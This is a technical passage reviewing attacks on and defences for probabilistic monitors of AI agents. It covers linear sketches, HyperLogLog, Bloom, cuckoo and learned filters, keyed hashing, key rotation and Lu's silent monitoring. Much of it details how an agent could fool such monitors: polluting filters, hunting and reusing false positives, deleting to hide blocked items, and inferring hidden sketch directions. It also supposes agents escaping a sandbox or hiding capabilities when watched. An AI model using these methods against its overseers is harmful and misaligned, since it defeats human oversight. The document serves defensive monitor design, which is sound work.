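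Doubling the number of counters only doubles the number of hosts the agent needs for this. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues published an attack on AMS that also needs a number of queries on the order of the sketch's size. Cohen and colleagues point out that this attack is tailored to a simplified estimator, whereas the classic estimator takes a median. Their own attack extends to AMS and defeats any correct estimator after on the order of k² queries against a sketch with k counters.

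### From particular sketches to all linear ones

CountSketch, Count-Min and AMS are linear, so each stores the product $Af$ of a fixed matrix $A$ and the frequency vector $f$. If $A$ has $k$ rows and there are more than $k$ possible items, some nonzero vectors have a sketch of all zeros. Adding such a vector to the input changes the true frequencies but not the sketch. For example, one connection to each of two hosts with opposite signs leaves a one-row AMS sketch unchanged.

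Every small linear sketch therefore fails on some inputs, and the risk depends on how quickly an attacker who can't see $A$ can find them. Hardt and Woodruff gave the first general answer with an attack published in 2013. It finds noise that barely changes the sketch. An attacker can add so much of this noise to a vector that a former heavy hitter makes up only a small share of the whole, yet the sketch still shows a heavy hitter. However, the number of queries is a high-degree polynomial in $k$, and the attack assumes that the monitor keeps the same estimator throughout each batch.

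Their proof allows the inputs to be any real numbers, but event frequencies are whole numbers, so it left open whether a linear sketch designed for whole numbers could be safe. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues ruled this out for distinct counts in 2024 and for norms in 2025, when they adapted Hardt and Woodruff's attack to whole-number sketches and inputs. As Woodruff and Zhou summarise these results, a linear sketch needs memory polynomial in the number of possible items $n$ to be robust on turnstile streams. Ordinary sketches need only a power of $\log n$. This matters because linear sketches are the best known algorithms for long turnstile streams.

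These results left open how many queries a sketch of a given size can withstand. In 2025, Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer reduced the number needed for an attack on the norm to about $k^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, but their guarantee is weaker. Either the monitor makes many errors during the attack, or the attacker ends up with an input that defeats the estimator best suited to the attack's queries. A monitor using a different estimator might still get that input right.

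*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) closes this loophole. For any fixed matrix with $k$ rows and more than $40k$ columns, the attack uses on the order of $k^2 \log k$ queries at constant accuracy. With probability at least 0.9, it produces a batch of queries, nearly half of which the monitor answers incorrectly.

### How accurate answers reveal the hidden direction

In Cohen and Stemmer's attack, every query combines a signal with noise. The signal is the frequency $w$ of one randomly chosen host, and is always close to 1. The noise consists of random numbers for $40k$ other hosts, scaled so that their norm hardly varies. The norm of the whole vector therefore depends almost entirely on $w$. To estimate the norm accurately, the monitor has to distinguish values of $w$ below 1 from values above $1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the accuracy required.

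The sketch has only $k$ rows, so it can't separate the signal from the noise. Some pattern of noise, called the hidden direction, produces the same $k$ numbers as one unit of signal. The sketch reveals the signal only through the sum $w + X$, where $X$ is an error that depends on how far the noise points in the hidden direction.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1. A signal of 1.1 with no error gives the same sum as a signal of 1 with an error of 0.1. If the monitor answers "high" for the first because of this sum, it will do the same for the second. An accurate monitor therefore answers "high" more often when the noise points in the hidden direction, and the attacker can detect this because it generated the noise itself. The attack goes as follows:

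1. Send a batch of queries and record whether each answer was high or low.
2. Compare the answers with the true values. If too many are wrong, stop, because the attack has succeeded.
3. Otherwise, add up the noise vectors that got a high answer and subtract those that got a low one. Most of the noise cancels, but the part in the hidden direction accumulates.
4. Make the noise in the next batch vary more along the resulting direction and less along the others, with the same overall length. Then return to step 1.

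As the noise varies more in the hidden direction, $X$ varies more too, until high and low signals produce overlapping sums. The norm still depends on $w$, but the sketch no longer contains enough information to tell which case applies.

A rough calculation shows where $k^2$ comes from when the answers depend only on the sum $w + X$. Each answer contributes about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in the hidden direction, plus random noise of length about $\sqrt{k}$ spread over the other directions. After $q$ answers, the total in the hidden direction grows to about $q/\sqrt{k}$, while the noise grows to only about $\sqrt{qk}$. The two are equal when $q$ is about $k^2$.

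### Why reading the sketch differently does not help

The monitor in this theorem is far stronger than any real one. It has unlimited computing power and access to the matrix, the attack, all earlier queries and the distribution from which the attacker will draw the next query. It can also change its method after every answer. But until it answers a query, it can observe that query only through the sketch.

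The monitor could round its answers or add noise to them, but accurate answers would still be correlated with $X$. Cohen and Stemmer's attack needs fewer queries against monitors of this kind, about $k^2$ without the extra logarithm, as long as the answers depend only on $w + X$ and fresh randomness.

A monitor could instead create decoys by letting its answers depend on other features of the sketch, so that the attacker's total points partly in irrelevant directions. The general attack overcomes this by using many smaller batches and adjusting the noise gradually, which adds the logarithmic factor. Individual batches may move the attack in the wrong direction, but the proof shows that enough of them make progress.

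As with distinct counts, deliberately wrong answers don't help either. A monitor that ignored the sketch and flipped a coin would be wrong at most about half the time, so no attack could guarantee an error rate much above one half.

Noise-based defences withstand about $k^2$ queries at constant accuracy, so the limit there is tight up to logarithmic factors. When the monitor has to be more accurate, each answer reveals more, so the attack needs fewer queries, roughly $k + \alpha^2 k^2$ up to a logarithmic factor. The usual defences are guaranteed to withstand only about $\alpha^4 k^2$ queries, and the exact limit at high accuracy remains open in some settings.

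These formulas describe how the number of queries an attack needs grows, but they are a poor guide to how long a particular monitor would last. Cohen and Stemmer did not try to optimise the constants in their proof, which uses at least $1{,}920k$ queries per batch. For a sketch with 1,600 rows, that is about three million queries before the first adjustment. The attack on AMS above needed about 5,000 tests for a sketch of the same size. The specialised attacks are therefore a much greater concern for a monitor that uses a standard estimator.

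### Summaries outside the limit

The theorem covers only sketches whose matrix stays the same while the attacker learns about it, so it does not apply to summaries that draw new randomness during the stream, as reservoir sampling does for every event. Some recent algorithms for streams with deletions or resets avoid the quadratic limit by refreshing what they store. Woodruff and Zhou list as an open question whether nonlinear sketches can help estimate the norm robustly on turnstile streams.

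The attack also needs enough items. If an agent can only affect a known set of at most $k$ items, a suitable matrix lets the monitor recover their frequencies exactly, so its answers are always correct and the agent learns nothing about the matrix from them. Cohen and Stemmer's attack uses $40k + 1$ items, or 64,001 for a sketch with 1,600 rows. An agent could easily invent that many request texts, but it might not be able to reach that many hosts.

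Refreshing the random choices makes it harder to combine summaries. Cohen and Stemmer note that the algorithms that refresh their contents keep a state tied to a single stream, so separate streams have no common representation. As a simpler compromise, a fleet of monitors could switch to a new shared matrix every hour. Sketches could still be merged by addition if they came from the same hour, and an agent would have only an hour to use what it had learned about each matrix.

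## Attacks on Bloom filters and filters that correct themselves

An attacker tries to make a Bloom filter give wrong answers about particular items. How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the monitor keeps in the filter:

| The filter holds | If an item tests as present | A false positive means | A false negative means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-bad addresses | The monitor blocks it or raises an alarm | A false alarm | A dangerous contact goes through |
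| Approved tools | The monitor allows it | An unapproved tool runs | The agent can't use an approved tool |
| Events already reviewed | The monitor skips it | A new event gets no review | A reviewer reads the same event twice |

A standard Bloom filter never produces false negatives, so the last column applies only to variants that allow deletions. False positives are most dangerous in the second and third rows, because nobody examines the items they let through. A monitor with a few hundred approved tools should store the names themselves, which takes a few kilobytes and causes no errors. Filters are more useful for lists with millions of entries, such as the fingerprints of approved files.

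### Filling the filter with chosen items

The filter described earlier, with 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, ends up with only about half its bits set to 1, because ordinary items often land on bits that are already 1. In a pollution attack, an attacker who can compute the hash functions picks items that each set seven new bits. By the time the filter holds its planned number of items, 70% of the bits are 1 and the false positive rate is $0.7^7$, or 8.2%, instead of 0.8%.

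An attacker who chooses only some of the items can still raise a Bloom filter's false-positive rate. *Security and Privacy of Hash-Based Software Applications* (Kumar, 2017) gives the example of a filter with 3,200 bits, 600 items and 4 hash functions, whose normal false-positive rate is 7.7%. If the attacker chooses all 600 items, three quarters of the bits are 1 and the rate is 32%. If honest users insert the first 400 and the attacker only the last 200, the same formula gives about 17%.

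An agent would have the best opportunity to attack a filter that records the agent's own activity, such as a list of reviewed events, because each of its actions can add an entry. It would have much less influence over a block list that only the operator can extend.

One defence is to use fewer hash functions, so that each item sets fewer bits. With $m$ bits, $N$ items and $k$ hash functions, an attacker can raise the false-positive rate to at most $(Nk/m)^k$. This bound is smallest when $k = m/(eN)$, which gives two hash functions for Kumar's filter. An attacker can then set at most 1,200 bits and raise the rate to at most 14%, but the rate without an attack rises from 7.7% to about 10%.

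In *The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters*, Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015) demonstrated attacks on three real programs: the web crawler Scrapy, Bitly's spam filter Dablooms and the web proxy Squid. They blamed developers for choosing parameters that suit only average inputs and for misusing hash functions, for example by cutting cryptographic hashes short. A full cryptographic hash is hard to match, but a filter uses only enough of it to pick a few positions. Picking one of 3,200 positions takes fewer than 12 bits, so an attacker can find suitable items by trial and error.

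The programs also had high false positive rates even without an attack. Kumar lists 5.7% for Dablooms, 9% for Squid and 45% for AIEngine, a tool for detecting network intrusions.

In their analysis of Redis, Filić and colleagues polluted a filter designed for 1,024 items and a false positive rate of 2%. Redis builds in a safety margin by sizing the filter for half the requested rate, so ordinary items would give about 1%. An attacker who chooses every item can set 7,168 of the 9,856 bits and raise the rate to 11%. A version of the attack that runs the hash function backwards for some items needed 53% fewer hash computations and still raised the rate to 8%.

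They also showed that an attacker can make a particular item test as present without inserting it, by inserting other items that together cover all of its positions. With seven hash functions, this takes at most seven insertions, and finding the items takes about 1,800 hash computations, however large the filter is. If the filter held events already reviewed, seven harmless actions could make a new, harmful one look already reviewed.

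The attack takes little computation because the hash function is easy to reverse, but it would still be practical with a stronger public one. For a filter of ten million bits, trial and error would take about 7 million hash computations, which a computer can do in seconds.

### Searching for false positives

An attacker who can't insert anything can still look for items that the filter wrongly reports as present. If the false positive rate is 0.8%, finding one takes about 125 attempts on average. Kumar describes how this could defeat a list of about 14 million known safe files, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distributes as a Bloom filter for forensic investigators. Someone with a contraband file could keep making small, reversible changes to it until the filter reports it as safe.

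That filter has a false positive rate of about 8 in 10 billion, so the search would take about 1.2 billion attempts on average. This is feasible because anyone can download the filter and test the changed files on their own computer. An agent with a copy of a monitor's filter and its hash functions could search the same way.

If the hash functions are secret, the attacker has to test each candidate on the real filter. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) gives the example of a mail system that keeps a filter of approved senders. A spammer can write to their own account from many addresses and see which messages arrive. The spammer wants to use the results to predict many more addresses that will get through, because each test requires a new address and the system soon blocks any address that sends spam.

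An attacker can also learn a filter's answers from timing. In Naor and Yogev's second example, a web proxy uses a filter to check whether it has stored a page. A false positive makes the proxy search its slow disk for a page that isn't there, and the user can measure the delay. An attacker who finds enough false positives could keep the disk busy with useless searches.

### Abusing deletions

A standard Bloom filter can't delete an item, because resetting the item's bits to 0 would also reset them for any other items that share them. A counting Bloom filter replaces each bit with a small counter. Inserting an item adds one to each of its counters, deleting it subtracts one, and an item tests as present if all its counters are above zero.

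Suppose a counting filter has three hash functions and a blocked host uses counters 2, 5 and 9, all set to 1. An attacker finds another host that was never on the list but tests as present because its counters, 5, 11 and 14, are all above zero. If the attacker can get the program to delete this second host, counter 5 drops to 0 and the blocked host tests as absent. The filter can't prevent this on its own because it can't distinguish a false positive from an item that was inserted.

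If a monitor keeps a filter of active sessions and removes each session when it closes, an agent can cause deletions by closing sessions, even without direct access to a delete command. To delete only sessions it has inserted, the monitor would need a separate, exact record of them.

Cuckoo filters also allow deletions. They store a short fingerprint of each item in one of two possible buckets, and deleting an item removes a matching fingerprint. Redis uses fingerprints with only 255 possible values. Filić and colleagues computed a second item with the same bucket and fingerprint as their target, using about 258 hash evaluations. Deleting the second item removed the target's fingerprint, so the target tested as absent.

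An attacker can also stop a Redis cuckoo filter from accepting new items. When the filter can't find room for an item, it adds another subfilter, but it allows only 32 and accepts a single item into the last one. With four slots per bucket, inserting the same item eight times fills both of its buckets in a subfilter, which forces Redis to create another. After 249 insertions of that item, the filter permanently rejects new items, although nearly all of its slots are empty.

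Refusing duplicates makes this attack harder, because the attacker then needs many different items that compete for a few buckets. Even so, Filić and colleagues made a filter with room for nearly four billion items stop accepting new ones after 8,507 insertions on average. A monitor that used such a filter as a block list could not then add newly discovered threats.

*Deletions and Dishonesty*, by Filić, Kocher and colleagues, points out that deletions also help an attacker who doesn't know the hash functions. The attacker can't predict which bits an item will set, but can remove the items that don't help and keep trying. The paper proves that secretly keyed functions still protect counting and cuckoo filters, and gives bounds that developers can use to choose a filter's size. These bounds assume that the attacker can't see the filter's contents. Hiding the hash functions by other means may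 not be enough. *Pollution Attacks on Counting Bloom Filters for Black Box Adversaries* (Reviriego and Rottenstreich, 2020) studies attackers who pollute a filter without knowing its hash functions.

### What cryptography can guarantee

Naor and Yogev define resistance to such attacks through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a set of $n$ items, and the program builds a filter for it using secret random choices.
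2. The attacker asks about up to $t$ items, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers.
3. The attacker names a new item that is neither in the set nor among those already asked about, and wins if the filter reports it as present.

A filter is resilient if no attacker can win with probability greater than the intended false positive rate $\varepsilon$. This means that answers to earlier queries don't help the attacker find the next false positive.

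Their main result is that, against attackers with realistic computing power, small filters with this property exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The requirement is mild because standard cryptography already relies on such functions, but it means that no arrangement of the filter's bits can replace cryptography.

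If every efficient computation could be reversed, an attacker could work backwards from a Bloom filter's answers to random choices that would have produced them, because the filter computes its answers efficiently from its random choices. After enough questions, a filter built from these choices would agree with the real one on almost every item, and the attacker could search this copy for false positives. A smaller filter must have more false positives, and Naor and Yogev show that an attacker needs fewer questions to defeat it.

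The result also covers filters that randomise their answers or change their contents after every query. So adding noise, which helps with some of the sketches discussed earlier, can't remove the need for one-way functions here.

To achieve this security, the program scrambles each item with a keyed pseudorandom permutation, a reversible function that looks random to anyone without the key, before inserting the item or looking it up. If the original filter takes $m$ bits, the protected one takes $m + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the length of the key. With a 128-bit key, the 1.25-megabyte filter for a million session tokens grows by 16 bytes. Naor and Yogev implemented the method using the encryption instructions built into most modern processors and found it essentially as fast as an unprotected filter.

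They also give a construction that works against attackers with unlimited computing power and needs no one-way functions. It uses on the order of $n \log(1/\varepsilon) + t$ bits, where $t$ is the number of lookups it must withstand. An exact list of a million 16-byte tokens takes 128 million bits. If 10,000 agents each caused one lookup per second, $t$ would pass 128 million in under four hours, and the exact list would be the better choice.

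The game leaves out some things an agent might do, such as insert items during the attack or read the filter's memory. Filić, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures*, allow both, as long as the key stays secret. They compare the filter under attack with a simulated filter that behaves as it would with honest inputs, rather than defining one way to win. If nobody can easily distinguish the two, the attacker can't do much better at any goal than chance would allow. They prove that keyed functions bring Bloom filters and insertion-only cuckoo filters close to the simulated filter. According to the Redis analysis, this broader protection roughly doubles the filter's size, while Naor and Yogev's adds only a few bytes.

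### Filters that correct themselves

Naor and Yogev's attacker has to name a false positive it hasn't already asked about, but a real agent can reuse one it has found. If the false positive rate is 0.8%, an agent that tries 1,000 unapproved hosts will find about eight that the filter reports as approved, and it can contact those eight as often as it likes. A secret key doesn't prevent this, because the agent no longer needs to predict which hosts will pass.

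Repetition also causes trouble even without an attacker. If a harmless host happens to match a block list and an agent's software retries it once a minute, the monitor raises 1,440 false alarms a day.

*Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2017) calls a filter adaptive if the chance of a false positive is at most $\varepsilon$ for every query, whatever the earlier answers were. The paper's broom filter stores the first few bits of each item's hash as a fingerprint. It reports a queried item as present if the item's hash begins with a stored fingerprint.

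For example, suppose a blocked host has the hash 01101001 and the filter stores only 0110. An agent contacts a harmless host with the hash 01101100, which also begins with 0110, so the filter wrongly reports it as blocked. Once the monitor discovers the error, it lengthens the stored fingerprint until the harmless host no longer matches. The fifth bit is 1 in both hashes, but the sixth is 0 for the blocked host and 1 for the harmless one, so the filter now stores 011010. A correction adds two bits on average.

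The filter stores only the first four bits of the blocked host's hash, so the monitor has to get the fifth and sixth from a larger record kept elsewhere, for instance on disk, that links each fingerprint to its original item. Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey call this record a reverse map in *How to Train Your Filter* (2026). For a million session tokens, the map needs at least 16 megabytes, the size of an exact list, so an adaptive filter saves fast memory but not total storage.

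Bender and colleagues prove that an adaptive filter without an outside record needs on the order of $n \log n$ or $n \log\log u$ bits, whichever is smaller, where $u$ is the number of possible items. The memory per item therefore grows with the size of the problem, unlike in an ordinary filter. The bound holds even if someone immediately reports every false positive to the filter, because the report doesn't identify which stored item caused the error.

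With the outside record, the broom filter needs only about $n \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of fast memory plus a constant number of bits per item. For a million tokens and a false-positive rate of 0.8%, the first term comes to about 0.9 megabytes. Corrections add little delay, since the program consults the record only when it is already checking the exact list. The guarantee still depends on hash values that the attacker can't predict, so an adaptive filter needs a secret key as well.

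This works well for a block list. Matches are rare, so the monitor can check each one against the exact list on disk before raising an alarm. The harmless host that would have caused 1,440 alarms a day then causes one extra disk lookup and no alarms.

A self-correcting filter is less suited to lists of approved tools or events already reviewed. Most items match these lists, and the monitor lets them through without checking, so it can't detect false positives. Checking every match on disk would correct the errors but remove most of the benefit of having a filter. The monitor could compromise by checking a random 1% of matches. An agent could then use a false positive about 100 times, on average, before the monitor corrected it, which may be acceptable for reading files but not for sending out private keys.

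### Betting on errors and hiding the contents

In Naor and Yogev's game, the attacker must name an item at the end, but Naor and Oved's *Bet-or-Pass* lets the attacker decline. The option to decline matters because a filter with a low average error rate can still be easy to exploit on some occasions.

An artificial example is a filter that has a 1% chance of reporting every item as present and otherwise makes no errors. Any single guess succeeds with probability 1%, so the filter passes the original test with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But an attacker can ask about one item that isn't in the set, and if the filter reports it as present, the attacker knows that every other item will also get through.

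The Bet-or-Pass test detects this by scoring the attacker's choice. A correct bet gains $1/\varepsilon$, a wrong one loses $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, and passing scores zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a bet gains 100 or loses about 1.01, so blind guessing breaks even on average. The filter is secure if no attacker can expect more than a negligible profit. In the artificial example, an attacker who bets only after seeing a wrong answer makes an average profit of 1.

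Tirmazi (2025) proved in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* that a standard Bloom filter fails this test in all practical cases, even with keyed hash functions. The share of bits set to 1 depends partly on luck, and so does the filter's error rate. An attacker can estimate that rate by making many queries, then bet only if it is above average.

An attacker gains very little from this failure. In a filter with 10 bits per item, the error rate typically varies by about 4% of its value for 1,000 items, for instance from 0.82% to 0.85%, and by only about 0.1% for a million. Developers who need the stronger guarantee can use a filter by Naor and Oved, based on cuckoo hashing and keyed functions, that passes the test.

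Tirmazi also studied what a stolen filter reveals about its contents. Suppose an agent obtains a filter that stores a block list of 500 hosts, along with the hash functions and any key. If it tests 100,000 hosts that include all 500 blocked ones, those 500 will match, along with about 800 others. The agent has narrowed the block list to about 1,300 candidates and knows that the other 98,700 or so hosts are not on it.

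Tirmazi's two private filters limit such leaks with differential privacy, which uses random noise to restrict what an output reveals about any one item. The filters are based on methods for asking people embarrassing questions. In Warner's method, anyone may sometimes give the opposite of the true answer, while in Mangat's only people whose true answer is no sometimes do so.

If a program applied Warner's method to the bits of a filter, some 1s would become 0s and cause false negatives. With seven hash functions, flipping 5% of the bits would make the filter miss about 30% of its items, which is too many for a block list. Mangat's method only turns 0s into 1s, so it would cause extra false positives instead. But its privacy guarantee is one-sided. A 0 in the finished filter is always genuine, so any item with a 0 in one of its positions is certainly not in the set.

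### Learned, stacked and adaptive filters compared

Some newer filters are designed to reduce errors by using information beyond the list itself. A learned filter puts a machine-learning model in front of a smaller, ordinary backup filter. For a block list of web addresses, the model might score each address based on its length and characters. If the score is high enough, the learned filter reports the address as present. Otherwise, the backup filter checks the address, which ensures that no blocked address goes undetected.

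However, the model's false positives become false positives of the whole filter. If the model wrongly flags a share $f_m$ of items and the backup filter a share $f_b$, the total rate is $f_m + (1 - f_m)f_b$. With a model rate of 2% and a backup rate of 0.8%, the total is about 2.8%, and enlarging the backup filter cannot bring it below 2%. A key on the backup filter doesn't protect the model, because an attacker can search for features that produce high scores.

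Tirmazi, Almashaqbeh and Bishop extended Naor and Yogev's game to learned filters and designed learned filters that are provably secure in it. One of these, the Downtown Bodega Filter, needs only $2\lambda$ extra bits, or 32 bytes with 128-bit keys, and adds at most one keyed permutation to each query. Like the original construction, it protects against new false positives but doesn't correct those an attacker has already found.

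A stacked filter uses a sample of past queries instead of a model. Its first layer holds the listed items. The second holds frequently queried items that the first layer wrongly reports as present, and the third holds any listed items that the second layer would wrongly reject. Further layers repeat this pattern. For example, if an agent fleet constantly contacts the same few code repositories, a stacked filter can record that they are harmless even if they match the first layer.

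Sabale and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison of learned, stacked and adaptive filters, using real datasets and several patterns of queries. The largest improvements they measured in the false positive rate, along with the main weaknesses, were:

| Filter | Largest improvement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | About 100 times lower, when queries resemble the training data | Queries up to 10,000 times slower |
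| Stacked | Up to 1,000 times lower, when a few items dominate the queries | Needs to know the queries in advance |
| Adaptive | Up to 1,000 times lower, when queries are adversarial | Needs a reverse map on disk |

These are best cases, so typical gains would be smaller. The learned filters were also erratic. When a few items dominated the queries, giving a learned filter more memory could raise its false positive rate from 1% to over 40%. Rebuilding the model as the queries changed did not make it reliable. The adaptive filter improved consistently with more memory. It was also the fastest to build and query, up to three times faster than the stacked filter.

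Sabale and colleagues recommend learned filters only for stable workloads where memory is very tight and slow queries are acceptable, and stacked filters where the pattern of queries is known and changes little. An agent that reacts to the monitor can change its queries as soon as the old ones stop working, so the monitor can't count on a stable workload or a known pattern of queries. The same researchers consider adaptive filters the most general choice, and the only one of the three with a guarantee for arbitrary sequences of queries. A keyed adaptive filter is therefore the natural choice for monitoring AI agents against a large block list, provided the monitor has room on disk for the original entries.

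## Secret hash keys, withheld outputs and cryptographic sketches

To exploit a summary's random choices, an agent has to learn something about them. A monitor can prevent this by keeping its hash function secret or by withholding its outputs. If the agent can read everything, the monitor needs a summary that either uses no randomness or can be manipulated only by solving an impractically hard problem.

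### Why a secret key protects a distinct count

A keyed hash function takes two inputs, the item and a secret key. The proofs below assume that it is a pseudorandom function, meaning nobody without the key can distinguish its outputs from random ones in a realistic amount of time. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues suggest using AES, a standard encryption algorithm.

Paterson and Raynal proved that a simple change of this kind prevents manipulation of HyperLogLog. The protection relies on repeated items leaving the sketch unchanged. Suppose an agent contacts hosts one at a time and sees the estimate after each contact. Only a new host can change the registers, and its hash value is a random draw independent of everything the agent has seen, so it doesn't matter which new host the agent picks. After 1,000 different hosts, the registers have the same distribution as they would if someone had chosen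 the hosts in advance. The agent may discover that a host barely affects the estimate, but only by contacting it, and by then the sketch has processed it.

The agent can still choose when to stop, so the sketch has to be accurate at every step. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that a keyed sketch can do this for insertion-only streams, using memory within a constant factor of the best ordinary sketch. Protecting against an attacker who can perform $n^c$ steps takes on the order of $c \log n$ additional bits. With a billion possible hosts ($n = 10^9$) and $c = 4$, the sketch needs roughly 120 additional bits to withstand an attacker who can perform $10^{36}$ steps.

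This argument applies to a single sketch that only grows. If a monitor clears its sketch every midnight but keeps the key, an agent can record on Monday which hosts leave the estimate unchanged and contact only those on Tuesday. Reviriego and Ting filtered items this way using a copy of the monitor. Sketches that share a key so that a monitor can merge them have the same weakness, which Ahmadian and Cohen's attack exploits.

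### What the proof for filters guarantees

Bloom filters are harder to protect because an agent may be able to look up an item without inserting it. If the filter reports the item as absent, the agent knows that inserting it would set at least one new bit. Filić and colleagues point out that a distinct count doesn't give this kind of advance information, which makes the proof for HyperLogLog simpler. For filters, their comparison with a simulated filter involves two situations:

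1. In the real one, the attacker faces a filter with a keyed function. It chooses the initial items, and can then insert more, look items up and read all of the filter's bits.
2. In the ideal one, a simulator runs the filter with a truly random function. When the attacker looks up an item it hasn't inserted, the simulator checks freshly drawn positions instead of the item's own, so the answer reveals nothing about where the item's bits are.
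3. A judge sees the attacker's output and guesses which situation produced it.

The two situations differ only if the attacker can distinguish the keyed function from a random one, or if some lookup gives a false positive in one situation but not the other. The judge's advantage is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + 2qP$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the advantage from attacking the keyed function, $q$ is the number of lookups, and $P$ is the false positive rate of a filter that holds the same number of honestly chosen items. The attacker therefore can't raise the false positive rate for a random new item by more than $\varepsilon'$.

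The bound is useful only when $P$ is very small. At a rate of 0.8%, $2qP$ exceeds 1 after 63 lookups, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Keeping $2qP$ below 1% for a million lookups requires a rate of 5 in a billion, which takes about 40 bits per item instead of 10. However, Filić and colleagues show that the term disappears if nobody can insert items after the filter is built, so a block list that the operator rebuilds every night needs only the key.

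Reading the filter's bits doesn't help an attacking agent much. The agent can compare the bits before and after an insertion to see which positions the inserted item set, but this doesn't reveal the positions of any other item.

The proof doesn't directly cover cuckoo filters, which apply two hash functions at different points. Filić and colleagues solve this for insertion-only cuckoo filters by applying a keyed function to each item and passing the result to the unchanged filter. A monitor could do the same with existing software by sending a database the keyed code for each host instead of the host's name.

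### What a key cannot hide

A key stops an agent from computing collisions on its own computer, but the monitor's outputs can still reveal them:

| Summary | What the key prevents | What an agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| HyperLogLog | Picking hosts in advance that barely affect the estimate | Find such hosts with one sketch and use them against another with the same key |
| Bloom filter | Computing items that fill the filter or test as present | Reuse a false positive it has found |
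| Count-Min | Computing which hosts collide | Find collisions from the estimates |
| AMS, CountSketch | Computing the signs | Infer the signs from the estimates |

A secret key helps Count-Min much less than it helps HyperLogLog, because Count-Min counts repeats. Once an agent has found a host that collides with its target, it can contact that host again and again.

Markelon and colleagues calculated how much a key reduces the damage. Suppose a table has $w$ columns and $d$ rows, and the attacker makes $Q$ insertions. If the hash function is public, the attacker can inflate the target's count by about $Q/d$. If the hash function and the table are both secret, but the attacker can still ask for estimates, the error is about

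$$\frac{Q}{d} - w\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The second term accounts for the effort of finding the collisions. For 1,024 columns, 4 rows and a million insertions, it reduces the error only from 250,000 to about 247,900. Markelon and colleagues found that a table large enough to prevent the attack would need memory proportional to the length of the stream.

The monitor also needs a hash function designed to be used with a key. Landau Feibish and colleagues note that network switches often hash with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a publicly known code for detecting transmission errors. They recommend adding a secret key or a random value, but a secret starting value for the CRC would not be enough. Changing the starting value alters the outputs for all items of the same length in the same way, so two such items that collide under one starting value collide under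 every other.

### Changing the key

When a monitor changes its key, whatever agents have learned about the old hash function is useless against new sketches. The change doesn't repair an old sketch, though, because any high values an agent has put in the registers remain there.

The monitor also can't convert an old sketch to the new key. If a register holds 7, some host had a hash value whose first 1 was in position 7, but the sketch doesn't record which host. Under the new key, that host might belong in another register with a value of 1 or 12. Changing the key means recomputing every earlier sketch from the original data, as Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, points out. An operator who wants to be able to do this has to store the original data, which the sketch was supposed to replace.

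A monitor also can't usefully merge HyperLogLog sketches that have different keys, because the merged sketch would count the same host as a different one under each key. Suppose an agent contacts the same 1,000 hosts every day and the monitor changes its key daily. A merged sketch for 30 days would give an estimate of about 30,000 hosts. From the separate daily estimates, the monitor can conclude only that the agent contacted between about 1,000 and 30,000 different hosts that month.

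Other summaries lose less. With Count-Min, the monitor can look up a host in each day's table, using that day's key, and add the results. With Bloom filters, it can check an item against all 30 daily filters. A false positive in any one filter makes the combined result a false positive, so a daily false positive rate of 0.8% becomes about 21% over the 30 days. Both methods require the monitor to keep its old keys. Anyone who steals an old key can then search for items that the old filter wrongly reports as present.

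### Withholding and delaying outputs

If nothing an agent sees depends on the monitor's random choices, the agent's events can't depend on them. The summary's ordinary guarantees then apply however the agent behaves. The hash function must still be secret, because an agent that can compute it can choose events that distort the summary without seeing any outputs.

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes a design close to this one for testing AI agents and calls it silent monitoring. The monitor records actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It doesn't query the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write to storage the agent can access. Its findings go to a human evaluator.

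Lu is mainly concerned that an agent that receives the monitor's findings may realise it is being watched and hide what it can do. If an agent escapes an inner sandbox but remains inside a controlled test environment, an alert can prompt evaluators to watch more closely while the run continues, for example to see whether the agent recruits another agent. They must stop the run if it could affect real systems or outside people, if it exceeds agreed limits, or if they can no longer monitor it adequately.

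Lu doesn't test the design or discuss sketches, but the design would work well with them. The only response the agent can see is a shutdown, and once shut down, it can't use what the shutdown reveals. Later runs could use that information if agents leave notes for each other or the developer trains a model on the results, so each run should have a new hash key.

Lu concedes that an agent may still recognise that it is being monitored. The agent may then behave better than usual, which could make an evaluation misleading. But the sketch still counts correctly whatever the agent does, because knowing that a monitor exists reveals nothing about its hash function.

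Withholding estimates is harder in ordinary use, because the monitor has to block unsafe activity and each block reveals something about the estimate behind it. One compromise is to delay the response. For example, a monitor could draw a new key every hour, withhold that hour's estimates, and act on them only when the hour is over. During any given hour, the agent would have seen only the effects of earlier keys, so the ordinary guarantee would apply to each hour separately, even if the agent changed its behaviour from one hour to the next.

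The disadvantage is that an agent can scan 50,000 hosts or send out a private key within minutes, so the monitor needs controls that act immediately in such cases. An exact limit on connections per minute would be safe to enforce at once, because an exact counter has no random choices to reveal.

Delays also help with long-term counts. Alongside the hourly sketches, a monitor could keep a sketch for the whole fleet, with its own key that lasts all month. Its monthly estimate would remain reliable as long as nobody acted on it before the month ended.

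Limiting what a sketch reveals protects it less than revealing nothing. In a thesis on privacy, Desfontaines suggests letting analysts merge sketches and request rounded estimates without reading the sketches themselves, but warns that an attacker could probably adapt by repeating the attack with extra fake records. Ahmadian and Cohen's result supports this warning, since one version of their attack needs only a single bit per answer.

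Information can also leak in ways the operator didn't intend. For instance, a monitor might take longer to process requests it flags, or write alerts to a log that an agent can read.

### Stolen sketches and stolen keys

An agent that steals the key can search for harmful items on its own computer, as it could with a public hash function. Stealing only the sketch's contents is less useful. For a single HyperLogLog sketch that only grows, the argument above holds even if the agent can read every register, because it still can't predict the hash value of a new host.

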